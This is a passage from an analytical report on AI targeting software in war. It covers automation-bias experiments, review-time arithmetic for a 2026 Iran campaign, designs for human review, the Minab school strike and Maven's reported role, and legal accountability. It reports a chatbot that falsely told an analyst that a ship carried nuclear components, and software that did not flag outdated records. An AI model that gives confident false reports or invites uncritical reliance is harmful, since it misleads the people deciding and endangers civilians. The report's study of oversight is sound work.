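The cadets did 2,360 rounds. About 44 per cent came with AI advice and half of those were easy, which makes roughly 519 easy rounds with advice. The study's analysis covers 516, so it appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, although the text describes a comparison limited to disagreements. If so, a cadet who was right, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The 44 per cent rejection rate therefore can't be read as the share of useful corrections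 that cadets turned down.

The figures on wrong advice include people who gave up a right answer, but leave out people who were already wrong and stayed wrong because the AI agreed with them. An analyst who already suspects the warehouse when the score of 0.87 arrives is in the second group.

People have died both when crews rejected a correct identification and when they relied on a wrong one. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 involving the Patriot air-defence missile, in which three people died. They write that the automated identification failed and that the crews' established practice was to leave the system on its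 automated settings.

If a force scores its reviewers only on how many false nominations they accept, a reviewer who rejects everything will get the best score. The force also needs to count the real depots that reviewers reject.

### How close is this to targeting?

The aircraft task resembles the part of targeting in which staff, often fairly junior, quickly classify an object in an image. It is much less like the warehouse decision, which requires information that isn't in the image.

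The advice in the experiments was also wrong about half the time. A system that inaccurate wouldn't stay in service, so the results probably look better than they would with a system in actual use. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 200 correct nominations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be a food store. Improving the software could therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch, though there would be fewer of them.

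The cadets typically finished in 12 minutes, with nobody's life at stake and no commander waiting. An analyst may do the same work for months. But a board and a commander still review the analyst's work, and they may catch a mistake or may assume that the analyst already checked.

Neither experiment could test what happens when software fails to raise an alarm. If the no-strike tool searches too small an area and leaves out the clinic, reviewers have no advice to reject. Kahn and colleagues add that staff might be required by an army's standing procedures to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. The staff would then be following orders, and a test of their individual bias wouldn't reveal the problem.

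### How much time did the Iran war leave?

A single team checking the 1,000 targets of the Iran war's first 24 hours one at a time would have had about 86 seconds for each. Twenty teams splitting the targets would have had about 29 minutes for each.

| Period | Targets struck | Time per target, one team | Time per target, twenty teams | Teams on duty needed for an hour per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
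| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 29 minutes | 42 |
| First 96 hours | 2,000 | 2 minutes 53 seconds | 58 minutes | 21 |
| First 38 days | 13,000 | 4 minutes 13 seconds | 84 minutes | 15 |

The last row uses the total in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). The number of targets struck fell steeply after the first day, which the averages don't show. The Central Command fact sheet cited in WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* implies about 250 targets on the second day, or nearly six minutes each for one team.

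The Pentagon hasn't published how many people checked the targets, so the table can only show how many it would have needed. It doesn't show that anybody neglected a review. Keeping 42 teams on duty around the clock would take 126 teams working eight-hour shifts, which is a lot of trained people but not an impossible number for the American military.

Planners may also have reviewed many fixed sites well before the war. That would have reduced the work on the first day but risked relying on old information, as reportedly happened with a school in Minab. But reviewers also spend time on targets they reject. If they had to examine 1,500 nominations to approve 1,000, a single team would have had 58 seconds per nomination.

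The figure of 2,000 targets in 96 hours comes from the sworn declaration about Maven and the chatbot Grok by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. The government filed it in a lawsuit over a Mississippi power plant that supplies the data centres of Grok's maker, xAI. In *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury in a Mississippi AI, data centre lawsuit*, Terrill (2026) reports that Stanley called the strikes "a testament" to the efficiency that Grok made possible, but did not explain how operators had used Grok.

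The declaration is good evidence of the pace of the strikes, but it doesn't reliably show what the software did. Cooper had given almost the same number for all American strikes, nearly 2,000 targets in under 100 hours, according to Israel National News. So Stanley seems to have been crediting the software with a part in the whole campaign, which doesn't mean it picked or checked every target. The government was also arguing that closing the plant would harm national security, which gave it a reason to stress how much the military needs Grok.

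Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review targets and that mistakes will follow. This is plausible, especially for the first day, but Feldstein gave no staffing figures. The shortest review times in public reports are the seconds per target that officers described for Lavender, but Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong.

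### Ways to arrange the review

An army can give its reviewers quite different tasks, and they would be much more likely to save the food store with some than with others.

| Arrangement | Effect on the warehouse | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the final output only | The analyst sees 0.87 and confirms | Fast, with nothing to show that it catches errors |
| Review the underlying evidence | The analyst checks the register and finds a food store | Research on automation bias favours it |
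| Record a judgement before seeing the score | The analyst has to say what the building is, and why | Untested in the aircraft experiments, where everyone answered first |
| Use two independent reviewers | The second may think of the register | Arithmetic, if their errors are independent |
| Plant known errors | None directly, but the army learns how often such mistakes get through | Indirect, from studies of highly accurate automation |
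| Escalate uncertain outputs | Probably none, since 0.87 looks confident | Indirect, from the cadets' response to information about testing |

**Reviewing the evidence** has the best support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 research review that found the most effective designs get users to engage critically with an output and verify it independently. According to the review, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

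A House bill from July 2026 would make a version of this compulsory by requiring commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years after it became law, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That would have saved the food store if the commander had chosen the business register as the source. But the commander could also have chosen the informant's report, a non-AI source that had already gone into the score. The bill would be stronger if it required a source that the software hadn't used.

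Asking analysts for their own judgement first keeps the score from influencing their first look and produces a record that shows whether the analysts or the program are right more often. But analysts who have committed to an answer may defend it against a good correction. The aircraft experiments can't show which effect is larger. The method is too slow for the thousands of objects in a week of drone footage, but an army could use it for sixty nominations.

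Two reviewers can miss far fewer wrong nominations than one. If each misses one wrong nomination in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 25. But if both look at the same footage and neither opens the register, they will mostly miss the same ones, so the second reviewer adds little. A second reviewer can also increase the number of real targets rejected. If each wrongly rejects one real depot in ten, again with unrelated mistakes, and either can block a strike, together they will reject 19 per cent of the real depots.

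Planting errors means adding buildings that the army knows to be civilian to the target list and counting how many the reviewers approve. Airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto X-ray scans. Suppose a cell gets three planted cases a day for twenty days and catches 45 of the 60. Its true detection rate is then probably between 63 and 84 per cent. No army has published such an estimate for its reviewers. Planted cases may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. The cases have to be realistic enough that reviewers can't spot them as plants, and the software must remove every one before the list goes any further, so that none of these buildings is attacked.

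Just Security reports that Gillibrand's bill would require extra human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs. Gregor Pavlin, an engineer at the defence company Thales, told the panel in The Hague that developers are trying to build in warnings for when a system may be less reliable. Such warnings help only with problems that the software can detect. They might even do harm if reviewers check less carefully when no warning appears.

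An army that can adopt only two of these arrangements should probably require independent evidence for every nomination and plant errors to test whether reviewers examine that evidence.

### Where the saved time goes

The military's answer is that software gives reviewers more time. Stanley recalled in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), which went to a House subcommittee in May, that analysts used to spend 16-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies. Tired analysts miss things. If a model watches the video and alerts them when something appears, they can spend their effort on harder questions, such as who else is in the building. Joseph Votel, a retired general, supports using AI to help select targets because, as he told Task & Purpose, it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people can.

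Civilians could benefit from this too. An analyst who no longer has to count trucks could check the register, look for families in the flats and ask whether the clinic is open. The system saves enough staff time to make these checks possible. Based on the Army's exercise results, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also reports, a 20-person Maven cell could add 200 people solely to check targets and still need 89 per cent fewer staff than its Iraq-war counterpart.

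Little public evidence shows that the Pentagon has used the time saved in this way. Stanley's statement measures Maven's success by the 13,000 targets struck and by targeting times that fell "from days into seconds". It says that AI is often more accurate than an analyst working alone, but gives no error rate and doesn't mention civilian harm. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found the department had begun shutting down its programme for reducing civilian harm, despite a legal duty to maintain it.

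Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on civilian casualties, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said software that only copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. Lewis also said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. For the warehouse program, such a feature could be as simple as a line beside the score showing what the town's business register lists at that address.

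## How is a harm traced to the software?

Attributing a harm to a targeting system means establishing what part the system's output played in causing it. Investigators do this by asking what would have happened if the output had been different. Who should answer for the harm is a separate question. Attribution depends on records that armed forces may not keep and often won't release. In the best-known recent case, the strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab, public evidence points fairly firmly to an outdated intelligence record and much less firmly to the software that processed it.

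### Two ways to ask the question

Suppose the bomb destroys the warehouse and kills six people packing food inside. An investigator can ask whether the strike would have happened if the program had produced no output (the no-output test) or a correct output (the correct-output test).

The tests give the same result for the warehouse. The analyst nominated the building because the program ranked it fourth of sixty, so the packers would probably be alive if the program had given it a low score or none.

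In a variant of this case, an analyst had already listed the warehouse because of the informant's report before anyone ran the program. The strike would have gone ahead with or without the score, so the no-output test clears the software. The correct-output test doesn't, because a low score might have made the analyst look again at the mistaken listing.

The correct-output test also depends on what the software was for. The food store did resemble the confirmed depots, so an engineer could defend 0.87 as a correct measure of resemblance. But if the ministry had approved the program to tell arms from food, 0.87 was wrong. Unless somebody wrote the task down beforehand, two honest investigators can disagree about whether the program made an error.

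Either test can also miss the effect of speed. If staff without software could have examined only six buildings that day instead of sixty, they might never have assessed the food store. To detect this effect, an investigator has to consider what would have happened without the whole system, not just without one of its outputs.

### Why the answer is often missing

Most bad strikes have several causes. The warehouse strike happened because the score was high, an analyst didn't open the business register and the board didn't ask about it. The packers would have lived if any one of these had been different, so it makes little sense to call the software one-third of the cause. But if the score and the informant's report would each have been enough to get the warehouse nominated, removing either one would not have prevented the strike, and the no-output test would wrongly indicate that neither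 mattered.

Statistics can help when there are many similar cases. Suppose staff using the software assess 1,000 civilian buildings and mistakenly strike eight, while staff without it assess 1,000 similar buildings and strike two. About six of the eight strikes are then due to the software, so each of the eight has, on average, a 75 per cent chance of being one that wouldn't have happened without it. The chance is higher if the software also saved some buildings that unaided staff would have struck. The calculation can't show whether the warehouse was one of the six, and no army appears to have published the figures needed to do it.

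For a single strike, the investigator needs the output the analyst saw. A platform that keeps updating its rankings may have overwritten that score before the investigation, and engineers may have retrained the model. If the new version gives the warehouse 0.55, that is weak evidence of how the earlier version scored it, especially if the engineers were fixing the fault that caused the error.

Even a complete log of the software would not show whether the analyst would have rejected the warehouse at 0.60. The analyst may not know, and has a reason to blame the program, while the supplier has a reason to blame the analyst. An army that does have good evidence may keep it secret.

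### What is established about Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab during school hours. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) summarises the findings of a United Nations fact-finding mission. The school was hit twice within a short time, and the second strike hit the upper floor, where children had moved after the first.

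Weapons specialists identified the missile as an American Tomahawk. The United States hasn't formally accepted responsibility, but Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*).

The counts of the dead differ, and nobody has published a final one. Iranian officials said in March that the strikes had killed 168 children, mostly girls, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives the same number from Iranian state media, but as the total killed, most of them children. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, while independent investigators counted 157,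 including 123 children. The UN mission's figure is at least 156.

The site was once military. The school stands on the inner edge of a compound belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). American databases had listed the compound as military for years. But commercial satellite images suggest that by 2017 walls separated the school from the base and it had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

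The UN mission found no evidence of military use at the school. It also concluded that the building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike on the base next door. If the mission is right, the mistake lay in choosing the target, and investigators should examine the intelligence and the people and software that handled it, not the missile's guidance. The mission's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than a criminal court's, and the United States didn't respond to its requests for information. On this point, though, its conclusion fits what Pentagon insiders have told reporters.

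### What officials said anonymously

Almost everything known about the software's role comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg about an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. Bloomberg published its investigation on 18 September 2026, and Torpey (2026) summarises it in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. The officials described three main failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and too much reliance on Maven.

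By their account, staff fed the Minab site, still catalogued as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into Maven along with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users at Central Command expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence. It isn't clear why, but Maven does flag objects in imagery, and users may have assumed that software able to identify a truck would also detect a record that was years out of date.

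Bloomberg reported in June that an analyst saw differences at the site as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The remarks never reached the people who planned the strike.

The officials also said the pace of the opening assault left less time for extra confirmation. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site beforehand. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school.

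These accounts are fairly credible because they embarrass the officials' own organisation. But "overreliance" is a judgement about what people were thinking, and colleagues facing blame for a deadly strike on a school would have good reason to say they had trusted the machine. Without the interviews and logs, outsiders can't tell how much of the explanation dates from before the strike.

### What is disputed

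Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. But after the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. According to Torpey, the features have reportedly caught some anomalies already. The additions suggest that Palantir could have built such a check earlier, but not that it had promised to.

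Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, gives a second account of why the United States chose the site. According to the UN mission, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there and failed to verify it sufficiently. Officials cited by Bloomberg instead described an old database entry. Both accounts could be true, since a tip about a commander would seem more believable if the database still listed the site as military. But if the tip alone would have led to the strike, Maven's recommendation made no difference.

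In March, President Trump said he believed Iran had bombed the school. In June he said that "nobody did that on purpose" and that "mistakes are made". The White House and State Department rejected the UN mission's report, which concluded that the United States had acted recklessly and committed a war crime.

### The unreleased inquiry

The Pentagon's inquiry, which opened in March, could settle much of this. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The same month, lawmakers called for the Pentagon to publish its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

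By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that senior officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have released it since.

The House's defence bill contained a clause from Representative Sara Jacobs that would make the Pentagon hand over the report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft had similar wording. A fixed calendar date would work better, because the 30 days don't start until the Pentagon calls the report complete, and in September the department still described the strike as under investigation.

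### Did Maven cause the strike?

On the public evidence, Maven probably didn't create the error. The outdated entry existed before anyone entered it into the software, and staff working by hand from the same database could have picked the same site. But they might have worked slowly enough that the site missed the first day's list, or that they had time to check a newer image. The no-output test therefore gives no clear answer.

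Whether Maven passes the correct-output test depends on what its job was. If the job was to rank the candidates it received, recommending a site catalogued as a Revolutionary Guard facility may have been correct. If the job included warning about old or contradictory records, the output was deficient. A warning might have saved the school, but if Maven had marked 400 of 1,000 records as old, hurried staff might have clicked past all 400.

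Investigators can't settle this by running the Minab record through today's Maven, because its new features might produce the warning that nobody saw in February.

Attribution is easier when the software invents the false information. In a separate episode that Torpey mentions, a chatbot used by an American special operations analyst wrongly reported that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. The US military nearly boarded the ship. If the false claim had no other source, the incident passes both tests, because the military would not have had that reason to board if the chatbot had given a correct output or none at all.

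### Which rule would have stopped it?

The outdated entry is the best-supported cause, and a limit on the age of records would have addressed it most directly. The Pentagon could have approved Maven on the condition that it recommend a building as a target only if somebody had confirmed the building's use within the past year. Ordinary code can enforce that by comparing two dates. The school had been walled off for about nine years, so a yearly check could have caught the change. The rule would fail, though, if staff renewed the date every year without looking at the site.

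A requirement to look at a recent image would very likely have raised doubts too. Analysts can't inspect everything satellites photograph, but they could check one recent image of each building on a target list. At five minutes each, 1,000 buildings would take about 83 hours, or just over eight hours for ten analysts working at once. By comparison, an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images.

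No test of Maven's accuracy on the data it received would have revealed that the analyst's remarks from 2019 were missing. Testers could have run a few sites with known changes through the whole process, from database to recommendation, and counted how many were recommended as targets. That would also have shown users that Maven didn't flag old records. The record of known limitations that Senator Gillibrand's bill would require might have corrected the same misunderstanding. It is less certain that users would then have checked for old records themselves.

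A random audit of the target list would have been less dependable. If staff had investigated 300 of 1,000 targets, they would have had a 30 per cent chance of picking the school. If the list had contained five similar mistakes, they would have had an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one, and finding one might have persuaded a commander to check the rest.

Some stricter-sounding rules might have made no difference. The July House bill would require a non-AI source, but staff could presumably have met that requirement with the same outdated database entry that had misled them. The bill would need to require evidence that is recent as well as independent.

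A rule against harming civilians, whether default or absolute, would probably have failed here as it would at the food store, because the forecast of harm would hardly have included children in a building thought to be a military site. The no-strike list would have helped if the school had been on it, but no public information shows whether it was.

A civilian-harm team might have caught the mistake, since its members would have had reason to ask who used the building. The one remaining person at Central Command couldn't have checked 1,000 targets this way.

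Some campaigners want a complete halt on AI target recommendations. A halt would have removed Maven's recommendation but left the database entry in place. It might have saved the school by shortening the first day's list, but tired staff might equally have copied the same entry onto a list by hand.

Rules about the data and the checks around the software are the most likely to have prevented the bombing of the school. A ministry that tested only how well Maven recognised objects could still have bombed the school, even if the model was excellent at that task.

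### Similar errors without such software

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone crew followed a white Toyota through Kabul for about eight hours. Intelligence had warned of an attack involving a car of that kind. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the people watching mistook his water containers for explosives. The drone's missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

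Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated and blamed execution errors combined with confirmation bias and poor communication. Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Once the watchers thought the car belonged to an attacker, ordinary errands looked like preparation for an attack. Video showed a child near the car two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child was easy to miss. He recommended having someone present to challenge the team's assumptions.

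Said didn't blame targeting software in the public findings. Outsiders can't rule out that some program helped to analyse the video, so Kabul is an imperfect example of a strike without AI. Still, people watching a screen could have made the mistake without one.

An older case, which involved no machine learning, resembles Minab more closely. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that none of the databases used to check the target had the embassy's correct location, although the embassy had moved about three years earlier.

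These cases show that an army's use of software before a bad strike isn't enough reason to blame the software, but they don't show that software is harmless. An old record that reaches one planner may lead to one bad strike, while a system that lists 1,000 targets can spread the effects of many old records in a day. To find out whether this happens, somebody would have to compare how often strikes planned with and without such a system hit the wrong building.

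The cases also differ in how quickly the public got an explanation. The Pentagon admitted its mistake in Kabul within three weeks, and Said presented his findings after about two months. More than nine months after Minab, the Pentagon has published neither an admission nor findings.

### The records an investigator would need

To find out whether a harm can be traced to the software, an army has to save the evidence when it makes the decision. Five kinds of record would cover most of that evidence.

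| Record | What it helps to establish | What is public for Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Every input, with its source and date | Whether the software used old information, or counted one source twice | Part of it, mostly from anonymous officials |
| The model version and settings, saved so that they can run again | What the same software would have produced from corrected inputs | Nothing |
| The output, with its rank, confidence score and any warnings | Whether the software recommended the strike or only listed the site | That it recommended the site for the first day |
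| What the reviewer saw, opened and decided, with times | Whether the reviewer had a fair chance to notice the error | Only general claims of overreliance |
| Anything a person overrode, with the reason | Whether someone dismissed a warning, a doubt or a rule | Nothing |

For the Minab entry, an investigator would want to know when someone last looked at the site, when someone last edited the entry and when Maven received it. If the log kept only the date Maven received the entry, a record from before 2017 could look new in February 2026.

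With the inputs and the old model saved, investigators can run the correct-output test on the software directly. For the warehouse, they could remove the intercepted phone call and run the program again. If the score fell from 0.87 to 0.52, the misunderstood call probably put the food store near the top of the list. If it stayed at 0.86, they should look elsewhere, perhaps at the roof. They would also need to remove sources in combination, in case two of them were each enough to keep the score high.

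Judging whether a warning from the software would have changed the reviewers' decision requires records of many decisions, not just the fatal one. Suppose reviewers at the same headquarters rejected 45 of the last 50 nominations that carried a warning about old data. A warning would then probably have stopped the strike, so its absence matters a great deal. If they rejected only two of the 50, the missing warning made little difference, because the reviewers would most likely have approved the target anyway.

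## Who answers when a recommended strike harms civilians?

The state is usually legally responsible when a recommended strike harms civilians, but in practice often nobody is held to account. An individual commits a war crime only with a guilty state of mind, and people who honestly trusted a wrong recommendation generally don't have one. A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty, but victims rarely find a court that will hear their claim.

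Suppose the warehouse turns out to be a clinic. The town's clinic had moved there from a building 200 metres away, and the trucks unloading at night were bringing medical supplies. The no-strike list still had the clinic's old address. The commander approved the strike believing the building held rockets, and the bomb killed nine patients and nurses. The business register would have shown that the building was civilian, but nobody opened it.

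### Why an honest mistake is usually no crime

The *Rome Statute*, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires "intent and knowledge" for a conviction unless it provides otherwise. Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow. Intentionally attacking a hospital is a war crime under the treaty. The commander meant to bomb the building but didn't know it was a clinic, and so lacked the required knowledge. This is true whether the false belief came from a program or a scout. The belief doesn't have to be reasonable. Judges may doubt that anyone sincerely held a foolish belief, but if the commander did, it still rules out knowledge.

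A charge of disproportionate attack would probably fail too. The treaty requires the accused to have known that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive, and the commander expected two deaths in the flats next door.

The difficult cases lie between full knowledge and an honest mistake.

| State of mind | The commander at the clinic | Enough to convict the commander of a war crime? |
|---|---|---|
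| Knowledge | Knows it is a clinic and bombs it | Yes |
| Wilful blindness | Strongly suspects it is a clinic and avoids the register so as not to find out | In some national courts, but unsettled at the ICC |
| Recklessness | Sees a serious risk that it is civilian and goes ahead anyway | At the Yugoslavia tribunal, for attacks on civilians, but probably not at the ICC |
| Negligence | Never considers the risk, though a careful commander would have | No |

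The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient intent in 2003, when it convicted General Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. ICC judges have read their own treaty more narrowly, generally requiring that a person was virtually certain of a consequence and not just aware of a risk. According to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, the legal scholar Marta Bo wants the court's intent requirement read to cover recklessness and *dolus eventualis*, a civil-law concept for knowingly accepting a likely outcome. Otherwise, someone who uses military AI while accepting that it may well hit civilians could escape conviction.

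*Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021) points out that the argument that recklessness is enough for guilt relies mainly on the judgments of international tribunals, while states have the primary responsibility for trying wartime offences. An officer's guilt can therefore depend on which court hears the case. The UN mission on Minab called the strike on the school reckless and a war crime, but a court that required proof of knowledge might convict no one on that finding. The ICC may never decide the matter, since neither the United States nor Iran has joined it.

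The choice between knowledge and recklessness matters more when software has a measured error rate. Suppose a commander knows that one in ten of the buildings the software nominates is civilian, and approves a list of sixty without further checks. The risk that any one building is civilian is 10 per cent, which is far from virtual certainty. But if the errors are independent, the chance that the list contains at least one civilian building is 1 − 0.9⁶⁰, or 99.8 per cent. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew some of the strikes would hit civilians, even without knowing which ones.

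This argument is too broad, because any general running a long air campaign can be nearly certain that some strike will go wrong, however careful the staff are. Recklessness is a better test because it lets a court consider whether the risk was justified. Approving sixty targets without checking them, in order to finish by evening, is much harder to justify than accepting the errors that remain after a serious review.

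### The analyst and the commander

The analyst who nominated the clinic has a strong defence. Under the Rome Statute, a person is liable for aiding a crime only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it, and this analyst was trying to find rockets. The defence would be weaker if the analyst had seen a red cross on the roof and left it out of the file.

The commander has more to explain, because the law of war requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take feasible precautions. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, argues that commanders may not rely on a system that is worse than their own staff at distinguishing civilians from fighters, and that doing so breaks the law even if no civilian is hurt.

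West holds a commander liable when a war crime follows any of three failures: the commander did not reasonably understand how the system works, the system's use was inconsistent with its purpose or the law, or the commander did not respond properly when the system malfunctioned or someone misused it.

In the clinic case, the answer to West's first question may well be no, since the commander treated a resemblance score as evidence of rockets. But a war crime must also have resulted, and that is hard to say if nobody knew the building was a clinic. Failing to take precautions is unlawful, but the Rome Statute doesn't make it a crime in itself. West's questions are a good guide to whether a commander behaved responsibly, but the answers can't substitute for knowledge that the building was a clinic.

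### Superiors

Command responsibility looks like a way around this problem, because under the Rome Statute it can punish negligence. A military superior is criminally liable if:

- forces under the superior's effective control committed a crime because the superior failed to control them properly
- the superior knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or about to
- the superior didn't take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent it or have it investigated and punished

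Most cases like the clinic fail the first condition. If the analyst and the commander committed no crime, the general above them had no crime to prevent, even if the general was negligent.

The second condition can fail as well. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that a system acting at machine speed may give a commander no warning before harm occurs, so knowing the system's general capabilities doesn't mean the commander "should have known" what it would do. This argument is convincing for an autonomous weapon on its first day, but less so for software that advises people for months. After three reports of misidentified clinics, a commander has plenty of warning, and staff who keep using the software as before begin to look reckless.

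Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, begin with a similar case, in which software flags a shelter for displaced families as a weapons store. They propose that judges treat targeting software as a "digital subordinate". Commanders already have to train their subordinates, step in to prevent violations and discipline offenders. For software, the training duty would mean designing it to comply with the law, testing it and correcting its errors. A commander who should have known that the program confused clinics with depots could then be guilty through negligence.

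The proposal puts the duty on people who can do something about the software, but it has two serious problems. A program can't intend anything, so judges would have to drop the requirement that a subordinate committed a crime. That requirement is most of what makes the doctrine fair to superiors. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers and procurement officers as commanders, although a software engineer can't order a soldier to do anything. The Rome Statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and in favour of the accused. If states want negligent reliance on software to be a crime, they should legislate for it openly.

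Scharf and Bazzy also suggest accessory liability for people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. That would cover the commander who approved sixty targets without checking them. But "more likely" is a very low bar, and some lawful decisions in war, such as attacking at night, would meet it.

### The approving official and the developer

The official who approved the program and the engineers who built it acted months or years before the strike. A prosecutor would have to connect one of their choices to a particular crime and prove what they knew at the time. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* describes a similar difficulty for commanders, who can authorise a system and later deny knowing about its specific actions.

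An official who approved the program after seeing tests in which it marked clinics as depots would be at serious risk of being held liable as an accomplice. Failing to ask whether the tests included clinics would be careless, but carelessness isn't enough to make someone an accomplice.

In discussing engineers' liability, West borrows the legal scholar Afonso Seixas-Nunes's distinction between malfunctions, which are unforeseeable hardware failures, and errors, which are unforeseeable software failures. Neither leads to criminal liability without human fault. The clinic's score of 0.87 doesn't fit either category well, because the program worked as its designers expected. If its tests showed that one flag in twenty was wrong, someone could foresee that it would flag civilian buildings, but not that it would flag this clinic.

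In civil law, it may be enough that the kind of harm was foreseeable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that a negligence claim requires only this, so whoever deploys an AI agent can't use its unpredictability as an excuse. A criminal court deciding whether someone knew about a particular clinic needs much more than foreseeability.

### The state

A state can be responsible even if no individual is found guilty. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules on state responsibility in 2001, and lawyers widely regard them as customary law. A claimant must show that the conduct was the state's and that it broke one of the state's obligations.

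Armed forces are an organ of the state, so what they do counts as the state's own conduct, even when they exceed their orders. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* adds that this holds whether a person or a machine carried out the action, so a government can't blame the program.

The second part is harder, because the rules on targeting depend on what the attackers could reasonably have known. If the staff had checked the register and a recent image and still found no sign of civilian use, the strike might have broken no rule, and the state would then owe the families nothing. West argues that states wanting the benefits of autonomous weapons must accept responsibility when those weapons carry out indiscriminate or disproportionate attacks, but a strike based on a reasonable mistake about one building isn't necessarily indiscriminate or disproportionate. In the clinic strike,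 the staff skipped the register check, so the state very probably failed to take feasible precautions. It would then have to end the wrongful conduct, offer guarantees against repetition where appropriate, and make full reparation.

The families would still need somewhere to bring the claim. Only states can sue at the International Court of Justice, and the state they sue must have accepted the court's jurisdiction. Iran brought a case there in May 1989, after the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relying partly on a 1955 treaty of friendship with the United States. The two governments settled in 1996, before the court ruled on responsibility, for terms that included $61.8 million for the victims' families. The United States has since withdrawn from the 1955 treaty, which would make a similar case over Minab much harder.

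Some of the Flight 655 families also sued in the United States and lost. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit accepted that courts can review military decisions in a suit for damages, but held that Congress had kept the government's immunity for combat activities in time of war. That immunity applied "whether those selecting the target act wisely or foolishly".

One of the court's reasons was that soldiers shouldn't have to worry about lawsuits while making life-or-death decisions in combat. That makes sense for a crew that thinks a fighter jet is approaching, but less sense for an office that had months to update a target list, and the immunity seems to cover both.

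### Can victims sue the supplier?

The same families sued the companies behind Aegis, the *Vincennes*'s computerised air-defence system, arguing that design defects had contributed to the misidentification. The Ninth Circuit rejected this claim too. It held that in wartime neither the government nor its contractors owe a duty of care to the people against whom the military directs force.

Two U.S. Supreme Court decisions in 2026 have weakened contractors' legal protection. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, a soldier sued a contractor whose employee, a Taliban operative, had carried out a suicide bombing at Bagram air base in Afghanistan. The Army had found that the contractor failed to supervise him. Lower courts dismissed the case because it arose from combat activities under military command. The justices revived it by six votes to three, holding that federal law doesn't block such a suit when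 the government neither ordered nor authorised the conduct at issue.

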